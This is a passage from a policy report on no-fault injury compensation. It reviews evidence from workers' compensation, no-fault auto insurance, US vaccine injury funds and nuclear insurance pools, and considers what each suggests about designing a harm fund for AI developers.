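| Coal mining deaths (Buffum) | Slightly different sample | Rose 25% | Rose 19% |

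In coal mining, a 20 percent rise meant one more death a year for every 965 miners.

Under both reforms, deaths rose in coal mining and fell in machinery accidents, even though only one of them abolished the question of fault. Both reforms raised payments to injured workers. Higher payments give employers more reason to prevent accidents and workers less, so the result depends on which of them can prevent accidents more easily.

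In factories, the employer was usually better able to prevent injuries. Manufacturers found they could prevent many by putting guards around blades and gears. A foreman could probably check on 60 men in two hours, or watch the whole floor from a catwalk.

Many deaths in coal mines came from roof falls in remote places where a miner worked almost alone, and a supervisor needed a day to visit 60 men. Mine owners paid miners by the ton, so a miner could earn more by finishing a load before setting new props under the roof. Under the negligence rule, a miner hurt this way would probably get little or nothing, because the owner could blame him for being careless. Once compensation was certain, he stood to lose less money by taking the risk. Owners responded to the new premiums with first-aid teams and safety training, but hiring enough supervisors to watch every miner would have cost more than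 paying the extra claims.

The coal results are evidence against the assumption that victims stay careful when the possible injury is serious. A miner who put off setting props took a small extra risk for extra pay, and the same shortcut could end in a bruise or a death. Fishback and Kantor likewise say that death rates and minor injury rates are likely to move together when the same kind of risky behaviour can cause both.

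Both sets of results have weaknesses. Chelius divided machinery deaths by each state's entire labour force, so the rate could fall simply because more people took office jobs. His result also weakened when Buffum controlled for more differences between states. Fishback's coal study controlled for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes, and Buffum found much the same with a sample he compiled independently. But part of the rise in coal deaths may reflect better reporting.

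### Modern workplaces and experience rating

By the 1980s every state had workers' compensation, so researchers could no longer compare states with and without it. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, used differences in benefits instead. They combined a 1982 national household survey with new federal data on deaths by occupation. Their results suggested that higher premiums made employers careful enough to offset any carelessness by workers. They estimated that job fatality rates would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation.

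That estimate comes from a single year of survey data, in which generous and less generous states may have differed in other ways. It also extrapolates to a country with no benefits at all, which nobody had observed for decades. And it covers the loss of workers' compensation, not its replacement with lawsuits. If injured workers could sue again, some of the incentive would return.

For less serious injuries, most modern studies find the opposite. Fishback and Kantor report that nonfatal injury rates tend to rise when benefits do. Employers may concentrate on preventing deaths because deaths cost them more, and workers may be less careful about injuries they expect to recover from. Workers may also report more of their injuries when benefits are higher, which could account for some of the rise. Researchers have tried to adjust for this but agree that they can't be sure they succeeded.

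If premiums make employers careful, higher benefits should raise injury rates less in firms whose premiums closely follow their own claims. Ruser tested this in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, using data on 25 US manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. A large firm's premiums depend more on its own claims than a small firm's do, so he compared the effect of benefits in larger and smaller firms. Higher benefits raised injury rates less in the larger firms, though the evidence was weaker for injuries serious enough to cause at least a day of missed work. Firm size is also an imperfect proxy for how closely premiums follow claims, because large firms are more likely to have a safety department.

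A more direct test comes from *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, published in 2023 by WCIRB, California's workers' compensation rating bureau. The study used more than ten years of claims and payroll data to compare employers that had just come under experience rating with unrated employers of similar size in the same industry. Three years after the first rating, the newly rated employers' claim frequency had fallen by 17 percent relative to the others.

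WCIRB also looked at employers whose rating got worse. California multiplies an employer's premium by a percentage that is below 100 for a good record and above 100 for a bad one. When an employer went from below 100 to above 100, its likelihood of having any claims fell by 5 percent more by the third year than that of other rated employers. This is weaker evidence than the 17 percent figure, because an employer usually gets a worse rating after an unusually bad period, and its next few years would tend to be better even if it changed nothing.

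The newly rated employers may also have differed from the comparison group. Employers generally become experience-rated when they grow, and a growing business may buy new equipment or hire its first safety manager anyway.

### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

The California study counts claims, and an employer can reduce claims without preventing injuries. Suppose a firm has 100 injuries a year and its workers claim for all of them. If claims fall to 83, the insurer's records would look the same whether the firm had prevented 17 injuries or discouraged 17 workers from claiming, for example by offering a bonus for every month without a claim or by paying small medical bills itself.

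Premiums also depend on the type of work, so an employer can save money without improving safety by listing its roofers as office staff.

Generous benefits can make workplaces look more dangerous than before, because they encourage workers to report injuries. Experience rating can have the opposite effect, because it gives employers a reason to keep claims down.

Comparing types of injury can partly show whether a reform reduced injuries or only the reporting of them. A strained back is easier to hide than an amputation, so if minor claims fall and serious ones don't, a change in reporting is a likely explanation. Ruser's results slightly support this explanation, because the benefit of experience rating was clearer for all injuries together than for those that caused lost work time. But the results could look the same if there were too few serious injuries to show a clear effect.

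The estimate by Viscusi and Moore mostly avoids this problem because it uses deaths. It is therefore a good reason to think workers' compensation premiums save lives, even if some of the 17 percent fall in California's claims came from suppressed claims.

### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

No-fault states kept the traditional negligence claim for injuries above a severity threshold. They set the threshold either as a dollar amount of medical costs and other losses or as a description of the injury, such as permanent disfigurement.

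In 1982 Elisabeth Landes compared fatal accident rates across states and years and concluded that no-fault laws had led to more deaths, especially in the states that restricted lawsuits most. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected that she had left out changes in drinking ages, helmet laws, speed limits, travel patterns and car size. *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (Gallo, 1984) reports that their revised analysis showed no significant link between no-fault laws and fatal accidents. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) reports that Zador and Lund's 1986 article used more years of data and found the opposite of Landes's result.

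Gallo, working for the US Department of Transportation, used a simpler method. For each of the 16 no-fault states, he divided the death rate per mile driven in the four years before the law by the rate in the four years after it. He calculated the same ratio over the same years for the 34 states that had kept the traditional system, since any national trend, such as safer cars, would affect both groups. The average ratios differed by about 0.7 percent, and he concluded that no-fault had no measurable effect.

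But his test could detect only large effects. He calculated that no-fault would have had to change death rates by more than about 7 percent for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, or by about 20 percent for a single state.

In *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, written for the research institute RAND, Loughran (2001) compared accident trends over a longer period, from 1967 to 1989. He found no evidence that no-fault had raised fatal accident rates in the 16 states.

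Other researchers did find an increase in fatal accident rates. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied all US states from 1968 to 1994. They allowed for the possibility that accident rates, or their underlying causes, had influenced which states chose no-fault. Cohen and Dehejia report that the study linked no-fault to higher fatal accident rates. An earlier version, *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, covered 1982 to 1994 and found significantly higher rates under no-fault.

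Cohen and Dehejia used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Most states had made insurance compulsory at the same time as they limited lawsuits. Either change could affect driving, and earlier studies had not separated their effects. Cohen and Dehejia therefore left out states and years with neither law, and compared compulsory insurance with and without limits on lawsuits. They also compared each state with itself over time and removed changes common to all states in a given year.

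No-fault was associated with 2.58 more deaths a year per 100,000 people, with a standard error of 0.71, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. States with stricter limits on lawsuits had larger increases, as one would expect if the limits caused them.

The result was much weaker when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each change in the law. The estimate dropped to 0.76 deaths per 100,000, which could easily be chance. They attribute this to the smaller sample, but that explains only a small part of it, because the standard error rose only from 0.71 to 0.86 while the estimate fell by more than two thirds. Perhaps drivers took years to adjust. Death rates in no-fault states may also have been diverging from those in other states for unrelated reasons, which would distort a comparison over 28 years much more than one over a few years.

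They also estimated that each one-point fall in the percentage of uninsured drivers increased traffic deaths by 2 percent, which suggests that people drive less carefully once they have insurance. However, compulsory insurance laws had no clear effect on deaths in a direct comparison. Their explanation is that drivers who stayed uninsured illegally became more careful.

### The 6 percent and 10 percent figures

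People cite this study for two different estimates of how much limiting liability raised traffic deaths. The 2003 paper estimates an increase of about 6 percent, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year, and the version published under the same title as Cohen and Dehejia (2004) also gives 6 percent. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), gives about 10 percent, or 5,160 to 6,450 deaths.

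The summary's death counts match the paper's main estimate exactly. A rate of 2.58 deaths per 100,000 people gives 5,160 deaths in a population of 200 million and 6,450 in a population of 250 million. The paper's smaller range is 6 percent of annual road deaths, which ran from 40,000 to about 53,000. The summary's counts are 10 percent of road deaths at the start of the period, when the population was smaller and deaths were higher, and about 16 percent towards the end.

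The 6 percent figure is therefore lower than the paper's main estimate implies, and the paper doesn't explain the conversion. Six percent can reasonably be cited as the paper's conclusion, but the uncertainty around it is wide. The four-year estimate of 0.76, if there is a real effect at all, would be an increase of only about 3 to 5 percent.

### Why the motor studies disagree

Gallo's result is compatible with Cohen and Dehejia's because his study could not have detected a 6 percent increase.

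American no-fault laws also restrict only some lawsuits. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes the restriction as applying to relatively minor injuries. A family can still sue over a death. If no-fault causes more deaths, it must be because drivers who worry less about paying for small accidents become less careful in general, and this sometimes leads to fatal accidents. This effect could well be small.

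The laws also varied and weakened over time. Cummins and Weiss (1991), in *The Effects of No Fault on Automobile Insurance Loss Costs*, explain that legislators did not update dollar thresholds for inflation. A threshold of $500 in medical bills excluded many claims in 1975 but far fewer in 1990. A study that treats a state as "no-fault" throughout the period therefore averages the effects of strong and weak limits.

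No-fault states were already more urban than other states, with denser traffic and higher incomes. Comparing each state with its own past accounts for constant differences, but if urban states were improving their roads or emergency care at a different pace, researchers using this comparison would wrongly attribute the effects to the insurance law.

Most importantly for the design of a fund, insurers in the United States kept experience rating under no-fault, charging more to drivers with bad records. A driver who caused an accident therefore still expected to pay for it through higher premiums. Cummins and Weiss argue that experience rating may even work better under no-fault, because insurers see more claims and can judge each driver more accurately.

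Quebec went further in 1978, when it almost completely abolished the right to sue over road injuries and introduced flat premiums at the same time. Rose Anne Devlin found that fatality rates rose. Because the two changes came together, her findings don't show how much each contributed. Flat premiums may also have led more high-risk people to drive, since they no longer paid extra for insurance. The rise is consistent with Winkler's international comparison, in which limits on experience rating appeared to be the main problem.

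Colorado ended no-fault in 2003, which allows a test in the other direction. Heaton and Helland (2019), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Auto Injuries?*, found negligible changes in the characteristics of injuries around that time. If restored liability had made people drive much more carefully, injuries might have become less severe. But the study was about the treatment patients received, and the number of crashes can fall without changing the mix of injuries.

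### New Zealand's universal scheme

Since 1974, New Zealand has run the world's broadest no-fault fund. It covers almost every kind of accidental injury, whether at work, on the road or at home, and the people it covers generally can't sue for compensation. New Zealand is therefore a natural place to look for evidence that removing liability makes people much less careful.

The statistical evidence is limited. Cohen and Dehejia cite a 1989 study by Ian McEwin, which found that no-fault laws raised road deaths in Australia and New Zealand. The study covers only road deaths, and on the roads the scheme replaced negligence claims that insurers had mostly paid. The scheme also began just after the 1973 oil crisis, when fuel prices and speed limits were changing how people drove, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

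McEwin's finding about New Zealand's road deaths also can't show how the scheme affected companies whose products injure people, which would be the most useful evidence for AI. Drivers have a reason to be careful even when they can't be sued, because they may well be hurt in the crashes they cause. A manufacturer that sells a dangerous heater doesn't face that risk, so it may respond differently when customers can no longer sue.

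### What carries over to AI developers

The workplace studies are a closer guide to AI developers than the motor studies, because employers and developers can both spend money to make many people safer at once, and can compare the cost of a precaution with the payments it will save. The evidence on workplace deaths suggests that employers respond to premiums that rise and fall with their claims.

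Employers learn about injuries easily, though, because accidents happen on their premises, during paid hours, to people on their payroll. A developer may never hear from a user who paid a tax penalty after following a chatbot's advice, and is even less likely to hear from someone who lost money to a stranger using its model. An employer's premium rises if its safety record is poor, but a fund that receives few claims has little basis for raising a developer's contribution.

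Experience in manufacturing and coal mining suggests that charging developers for losses would work well where developers can prevent the harm themselves. A developer installs a check on tax answers once, like a guard on a machine, and it protects every user, careful or not. Charging developers would work less well where safety depends on users checking answers for themselves, since some might stop checking if a fund covered their losses, as some miners stopped setting props in time.

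A developer that runs its own chatbot can at least monitor conversations automatically, much as a foreman could watch a factory floor. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't see how people use it, so its position is closer to the mine owner's. Making that developer pay for all the resulting harm might mostly raise its costs, or persuade it not to release the model.

The motor studies probably understate how much developers would react to losing liability. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful regardless of liability, because a crash can kill them, and insurance already covered most of their liability before no-fault laws. Those laws removed part of a fairly weak incentive, yet several studies still find more deaths. A developer's managers face no physical danger when their chatbot gives bad medical advice. If a fund with a flat levy also barred lawsuits, only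 reputation, regulation and conscience would give them a reason to be careful. Quebec's reform is the closest equivalent to such a fund in these studies.

It would be hard to find out whether an AI fund was working. Economists studying roads and workplaces had dozens of states to compare, and they could count deaths when they didn't trust the other figures. There are only a few large AI developers, they replace their models every few months, and a $40 loss isn't officially recorded the way a death is. If claims against a developer fell by 17 percent after a fund began rating it, officials couldn't tell from the claims alone whether the model had become safer or the developer had made claiming more difficult. They would need someone other than the developer to survey users regularly about their losses, including those they hadn't claimed for.

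## Records of the vaccine injury funds

The United States runs two no-fault funds for vaccine injuries. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (the routine fund) covers 16 types of vaccine, including the annual flu shot and most routine childhood vaccines. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (the emergency fund) covers vaccines, drugs and equipment for public health emergencies, including the COVID-19 vaccines. Their records show how much remains in dispute when claimants don't have to prove fault, and what keeps products safe when manufacturers don't pay for the injuries.

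### Why Congress created the routine fund

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, because they believed it had given their children seizures and brain damage. Some won. According to CBS News' *Vaccine court*, all but one of the manufacturers then left the market, and the vaccine ran short. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) says Congress also worried about lower immunization rates and about companies giving up on new vaccines. In 1986, Congress passed a law that set up the fund and restricted lawsuits against manufacturers and the people who give the injections.

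Many families also fared badly in lawsuits. If the manufacturer had properly warned of a rare side effect, the family of a child who suffered it could receive nothing.

Congress had an unusual reason to shield vaccine manufacturers from liability, because vaccination slows the spread of disease and so also protects people who are not vaccinated. Society therefore gains when companies make more vaccine than their customers alone would pay for. The greater danger was that companies would make too little vaccine, whereas economists usually worry that weak liability encourages too much of a risky activity. This argument is much weaker for AI developers, since a chatbot that gives tax advice does little for people who don't use it.

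### One petition, from injury to payment

Jacob Thompson of St. Louis had a combination shot against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough at his six-month check-up in 2012. CBS News reports that he began having seizures a few hours later and that doctors eventually diagnosed a rare and severe form of epilepsy. His parents took the case to a lawyer who specialises in vaccine injuries.

A family like the Thompsons files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the manufacturer takes no part. For an injury, the family must generally file within three years of the first symptom. The family must submit medical records showing that the effects lasted more than six months or led to surgery in hospital.

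The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of the health department that runs both funds, reviews the records. Justice Department lawyers then file the government's position. One of eight *special masters*, court officers who work much like judges but without a jury, decides whether the family is entitled to compensation and, if so, how much. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes two ways to prove causation.

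The easier way is to rely on the presumption for injuries listed in the Vaccine Injury Table. It applies, for example, if a patient develops chronic arthritis between seven and 42 days after a rubella vaccine. The government can still win by proving that something else was the more likely cause.

For any other injury, the petitioner has to prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. A federal appeals court explained what this requires in *Althen v. Secretary of HHS* (2005), a case about a woman who fell ill after a tetanus shot. Under the *Althen test*, a petitioner needs

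- a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury,
- a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for this injury, and
- a gap between vaccination and injury that fits the theory.

The medical theory corresponds to general causation and the logical sequence to specific causation, but the test is easier to meet than those terms suggest. The court held that petitioners don't need published studies to support their theory, because scientists often can't explain how a vaccine affects the body. It also held that special masters should resolve close calls in the petitioner's favour.

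In Jacob's case, the special master found that the vaccinations had more likely than not aggravated an underlying genetic mutation. In July 2025, when he was 13, the family received a judgment of $2.1 million and an annuity to pay for his future care.

The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings without an overall limit. It pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Congress set those amounts in 1986, and prices have roughly tripled since. The fund also pays petitioners' lawyers by the hour, usually even when the petition fails, and they may not take a share of the award.

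The money comes from a vaccine tax of $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). The tax is therefore $0.75 on a flu shot and $2.25 on a shot against measles, mumps and rubella.

### Why a payment is not proof of harm

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* reports that people filed 30,096 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026. By that date, the court had found 13,310 of them compensable and dismissed 13,360. The fund had paid out about $5.6 billion, with $5.0 billion going to petitioners and most of the rest to their lawyers.

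These numbers don't measure how many people vaccines have injured. According to *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025), 1,452 petitions ended in compensation between June 2024 and November 2025, and 691 of those were settled without the health department accepting that compensation was due. In a settlement, neither the department nor the court finds that the vaccine caused the injury. The government may settle because it could lose at a hearing, or because a hearing would not be worth the cost.

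A ruling in the petitioner's favour can be wrong about what caused the injury. Renée Gentry, the Thompsons' lawyer, told CBS News that the fund surely compensates some people whose injuries science might not attribute to a vaccine. She thinks Congress intended this because it would rather pay some people who were not injured by a vaccine than deny compensation to someone who was.

The count could also be too low, because most Americans have never heard of the fund, and others miss the deadline or recover within six months. HRSA puts the payment rate, which does not measure the risk of injury, at about one for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024. Its own figures, 11,050 compensated petitions and 5.65 billion doses, give a rate of almost two per million.

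The chance of payment varies greatly between vaccines. Of the decided petitions that were filed from 2006 to 2024, 86 percent of those over flu vaccine led to compensation, compared with 25 percent of those over the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer. Much of the difference probably comes from the injury table. Shoulder injuries are on the table and are the most common reason for payment, and most people who have them are adults who had a flu shot. Many HPV petitions concern a disorder that makes the heart race when a person stands up. This disorder is not on the table, and special masters have rarely blamed it on the vaccine.

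Experience rating would be difficult for an AI harm fund that settled most of its cases. If each settlement raised the developer's contribution, the contribution would depend on the government's willingness to settle as well as on how much harm the model caused. Officials could avoid this by paying claimants through settlements but basing contributions on separate estimates of harm.

### Delay and adversarial hearings

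Congress wanted special masters to decide petitions quickly and informally. By 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), some lawmakers already thought the proceedings had become too formal and adversarial. Congress gave special masters 240 days to decide a petition, and allowed petitioners to leave the program and sue if they had no decision by then.

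Special masters rarely meet that deadline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2014 that petitions filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years. Ryan Farrell, a power-line worker from the Boston area, filed a petition in 2019 over an autoimmune disease that began after a tetanus shot. The special master ruled for him in July 2025, but the court had still not decided how much he should get when CBS News reported on his case that autumn.

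Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, examined almost three decades of the fund's history in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015). She concluded that it had failed to deliver the speed and simplicity Congress promised. Lawyers on both sides hire medical experts and contest the evidence much as they would in an ordinary trial. She warns reformers not to expect a specialised tribunal to be quick merely because it ignores fault.

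In the largest dispute, thousands of families petitioned in the early 2000s, claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Three special masters spent most of a decade on test cases. They heard dozens of medical experts, considered hundreds of scientific articles and found no link. Eight judges upheld their decisions on appeal. The court dismissed 4,342 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, almost a third of all the dismissals in the fund's history.

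The families in these cases didn't have to show that a manufacturer had been careless, but they still needed years of expert evidence about causation. Removing the fault requirement doesn't help establish why a particular child fell ill. Mungwira and colleagues found that vaccine injury schemes in other countries also require evidence of a causal link, so the problem is not unique to American procedure.

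Defenders of the fund reply that the autism cases distort its record. Without them, the Government Accountability Office's average time falls from five and a half years to about three and a half. HRSA now gives a typical time of two to three years, which Rizek says is faster than other injury claims. Gentry points out that petitioners have less to prove than in an ordinary court. They also win more often than the total since 1988 suggests. About 85 percent of the petitions in Pearlman's figures led to compensation.

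The fund pays many people who would probably have lost an ordinary lawsuit, or never have brought one, but it takes far longer than Congress intended. Part of the delay is due to a shortage of staff. The law still allows only eight special masters, although petitions rose by 62 percent between 2015 and 2025, and more than 3,400 were waiting in September 2025.

The cost of arguing about causation has also grown relative to awards. In fiscal year 2016, the fund paid petitioners' lawyers about 10 cents for every dollar that petitioners received. By 2025 it paid them about 45 cents, partly because the average award had fallen from about $334,000 to $138,000 as the fund handled more claims for minor injuries. These legal fees don't include the cost of the government's own lawyers, medical reviewers and special masters. Going by the estimates Shavell cites, the fund is probably still cheaper to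 run than litigation but far more expensive than accident insurance can be.

In 2025 the fund spent about $61,000 on petitioners' lawyers for each award it paid. No fund could spend that much on a $40 loss from a chatbot's tax advice. For small losses, officials would have to presume causation from simple records, such as a chat log and a penalty notice, or estimate the harm for whole groups of users.

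### The emergency fund

Congress created the emergency fund in a 2005 law that protects companies making products for public health emergencies. People who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them have to use this fund, because the law bars them from suing unless they can show wilful misconduct. The emergency fund's rules are much less generous than the routine fund's.

| | Routine fund | Emergency fund |
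|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A special master; petitioners can appeal to the courts | HRSA; claimants can ask it to reconsider but cannot appeal to a court |
| Proof for injuries not on a table | More likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, valid" evidence of direct causation |
| Usual time limit for an injury | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Lawyers' fees | The fund usually pays | The claimant pays |
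| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Successful claims | 13,310 found compensable | 149 found eligible, 90 paid |

By 1 June 2026, HRSA had rejected 98 percent of the emergency fund claims it had decided, according to its *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Almost all the claims concerned COVID-19 products, and 60 of those claimants had received money.

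Most of the rejected claims failed for reasons other than the strict standard of proof. Of the 7,855 rejected claims, 3,081 failed because the claimant had not sent the required medical records, 2,673 because the claimant had missed the deadline, and 419 because the claim did not concern a product that the fund covers. The remaining 1,682, about a fifth, failed because the claimant had not met the standard of proof or had no injury that the fund covers.

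Even so, the standard is severe. Of the claims that HRSA accepted or rejected on the evidence, about 8 percent succeeded. This rate can't be fairly compared with the routine fund's, because lawyers screen most petitions to that fund and collect the records before filing. The emergency fund doesn't pay lawyers' fees, so many people apply without a lawyer, and HRSA receives weak or incomplete claims that a lawyer would have turned away or fixed.

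Even a fund that never considers fault can deny most people compensation through its deadlines, paperwork and refusal to pay for lawyers. Similar rules would cause trouble in an AI fund because people may take more than a year to connect an injury with a chatbot, and the developer may hold the records they need.

Under a 1979 law, the British government pays a single fixed sum, which Parliament raised to £120,000 in 2007, to people severely disabled by a vaccine. Claimants must show that the vaccine probably caused their disability and that the disability is at least 60 percent. People with lesser injuries get nothing, even if they prove the cause. Recipients can still sue, and some who were paid after a COVID-19 vaccination have sued the manufacturer, AstraZeneca. Because the scheme leaves manufacturers liable, it does less to weaken their incentive to make vaccines safe than either American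 fund does.

### What keeps vaccines safe

The American vaccine tax is flat, so it doesn't vary with each manufacturer's record. It also doesn't closely track the industry's total harm. At the end of November 2025, the routine fund held $4.7 billion, enough for almost 23 years of spending at the 2025 rate. In the first two months of that fiscal year, the fund earned more from investments than from the tax.

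In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court removed most of the threat of lawsuits that could still make manufacturers careful. Hannah Bruesewitz had developed seizures after a DTP vaccination in 1992. After a special master rejected the family's petition, her parents sued Wyeth, which owned the company that had made the vaccine, and argued that a safer design had been available. The 1986 law protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine was properly prepared and came with proper directions and warnings. The court held, six to two, that this protection rules out every claim that a manufacturer should have used a different design.

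Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, disagreed and would have required the manufacturer to show that no safer design had been feasible. Otherwise, she wrote, the law left a "regulatory vacuum", because nobody would make manufacturers update their designs as science advanced. The majority replied that Congress had left design to federal regulators and had protected manufacturers from lawsuits in exchange for their payments to the fund.

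The manufacturer therefore pays almost nothing for harm caused by a vaccine's design. The law still allows claims over badly made batches or inadequate warnings, but generally only after the injured person has gone through the fund. Hundreds of people who blame the HPV vaccine Gardasil for their illnesses have joined lawsuits against its maker, Merck, and many of them left the fund once the 240 days had passed. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions.

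Vaccine safety therefore depends mainly on regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses a vaccine only after clinical trials. Doctors and manufacturers then report suspected side effects to a national database, which the 1986 law called for. In 1999, reports to this database, rather than a lawsuit, alerted health officials that RotaShield, a new vaccine against a stomach virus, might cause a dangerous bowel blockage in some infants. Officials suspended its use within a year of its licensing, and its maker, also Wyeth, withdrew it.

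The history of the whooping cough vaccine is less reassuring. Japan switched to a version with fewer side effects in 1981, but the FDA didn't license one for American infants until 1996. The delay may fit the vacuum that Sotomayor described, although the threat of lawsuits had not led American manufacturers to switch by 1986, when families could still sue them freely. The newer vaccine also turned out to protect for a shorter time, so it is less clear that regulators should have moved faster.

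Shoulder injuries are a clearer example of a weak incentive. They come from injections in the wrong place, so better technique could prevent many of them. But the 1986 law shields the people who give the injections as well as the manufacturers, and the fund pays for the injuries out of the tax, so a pharmacy that trains its staff badly pays nothing extra. Vaccine licensing will not fix this, because the problem is how the injection is given rather than the vaccine itself.

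The strongest evidence in favour of the shield comes from *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), in which the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 law, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, would pay for flu shots. She compared clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases with trials for other diseases, before and after each policy. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new trials, though she found no similar increase in earlier stages of research.

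That result shows that vaccine companies respond to profits, which relief from lawsuits can raise. But two of the three policies raised sales, so the overall figure doesn't isolate the effect of limiting liability. The study also measured how many vaccines companies tested, not how safe the vaccines were. And unlike vaccine makers in the 1980s, AI companies have not left their market for fear of lawsuits.

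An AI fund that copied the vaccine model would lack that model's most important safeguard, which is regulatory approval before sale. A company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a vaccine, but an American developer can release a chatbot without clinical trials or a licence. A flat levy with no right to sue would therefore remove the pressure of liability on developers without an approval process to replace it.

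### Who controls the injury table

The injury table determines who benefits from the presumption, so people have reason to contest what it lists. The health secretary can add or remove injuries by regulation. The secretary must consult an advisory commission and hold a public hearing, but doesn't need the commission's approval. HRSA acknowledges that the table includes conditions for both scientific and policy reasons.

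The department added shoulder injuries to the vaccine injury table in 2017. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, it proposed to remove them. Law360's *Proposed Vaccine Injury Rule Raises COVID-19 Concerns* reports that the advisory commission had unanimously rejected the idea, and that no secretary had ever gone ahead without its approval. The department published the final rule in January 2021, as the administration was changing. In March, before the rule had taken effect, HHS (2021) proposed to rescind it, and shoulder injuries stayed on the table.

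There is now pressure to lengthen the tables. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. He told CBS News that the routine fund had become a system of "delay, denial, and systematic cruelty", and that he wanted broader definitions of seizures and brain disorders on its table. The figures support his complaint about delay much better than the one about denial. KFF Health News reports that one of Kennedy's senior advisers is a lawyer who has represented hundreds of people in vaccine cases.

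Autism is not listed on the Vaccine Injury Table, but some of the conditions Kennedy wants to redefine can occur with it. A broad enough definition could let families benefit from a presumption that a vaccine caused the autism, although three special masters and eight judges found no evidence for this. It could also exhaust the fund, whose $4.7 billion would cover about 2,200 awards as large as the Thompsons' judgment. After a change to the table, people have two years to file claims for injuries that occurred up to eight years before the change.

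Kennedy's department has also planned a first table for COVID-19 products, which would belong to the emergency fund. In July 2026, CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported that the department would propose the table in November and take comments until January 2027. Such a table is defensible, because COVID-19 vaccines carry a rare risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, especially in young men, and a presumption would spare those patients a standard of proof that hardly anyone has met. It would also give newly eligible people another year to file. But Kennedy once called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made, so critics have reason to fear that he will list injuries with much weaker evidence.

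It is unclear whether the department has kept to its timetable. In December, Natural News' *HHS's Broken Promises* (2026) repeated a claim by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead, that the department had missed a deadline of 30 November. Neither Natural News nor the group is a reliable source, though a missed deadline would not be surprising in federal rulemaking. Even if the department has published the proposal, claimants cannot benefit until it has considered the comments and issued a final rule.

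The department can influence the evidence as well as the table. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a plan the department announced in October 2026, which includes a new clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Better reporting could reveal injuries that doctors now overlook. It will also raise the number of reports even if vaccines are no more dangerous, just as workers' compensation raised the number of reported workplace injuries.

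Courts offer some protection, since anyone affected by a change to the table can challenge it as unlawful. But lawsuits take time, and judges usually defer to an agency on scientific questions if it has explained its reasoning.

A table for AI injuries might attract even more lobbying. Vaccine makers pay the same tax however many injuries the table lists, so a new entry costs them little directly. Under experience rating, each injury added to an AI table would raise the contributions of the developers whose models were involved. Those developers would have a strong financial reason to oppose new entries, and they would hold much of the evidence about whether an injury belonged on the table.

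## Records of the nuclear insurance pools

American nuclear insurance exists mainly to cover a disaster that the country has never had and that could cost more than any power company owns, whereas the vaccine funds pay for injuries that happen every year.

In the 1950s, private companies hesitated to build reactors because insurers would cover only $60 million of damage to the public. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the law was meant both to guarantee money for victims and to stop the threat of enormous claims from keeping companies out of the industry.

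### Two layers of insurance and a cap

Under the original law, private insurers would pay for the first $60 million of damage from an accident and the government for the next $500 million. Liability was limited to the total, $560 million.

In 1975, Congress began to shift the government's part to the industry. It required the owners of large reactors to promise a *retrospective premium* of up to $5 million per reactor, payable only after an accident, including one at another company's plant. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so the promises came to $400 million. Insurers were offering another $160 million, which brought the total to the $560 million cap without any government money.

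Congress has since raised the premium and extended the law through 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
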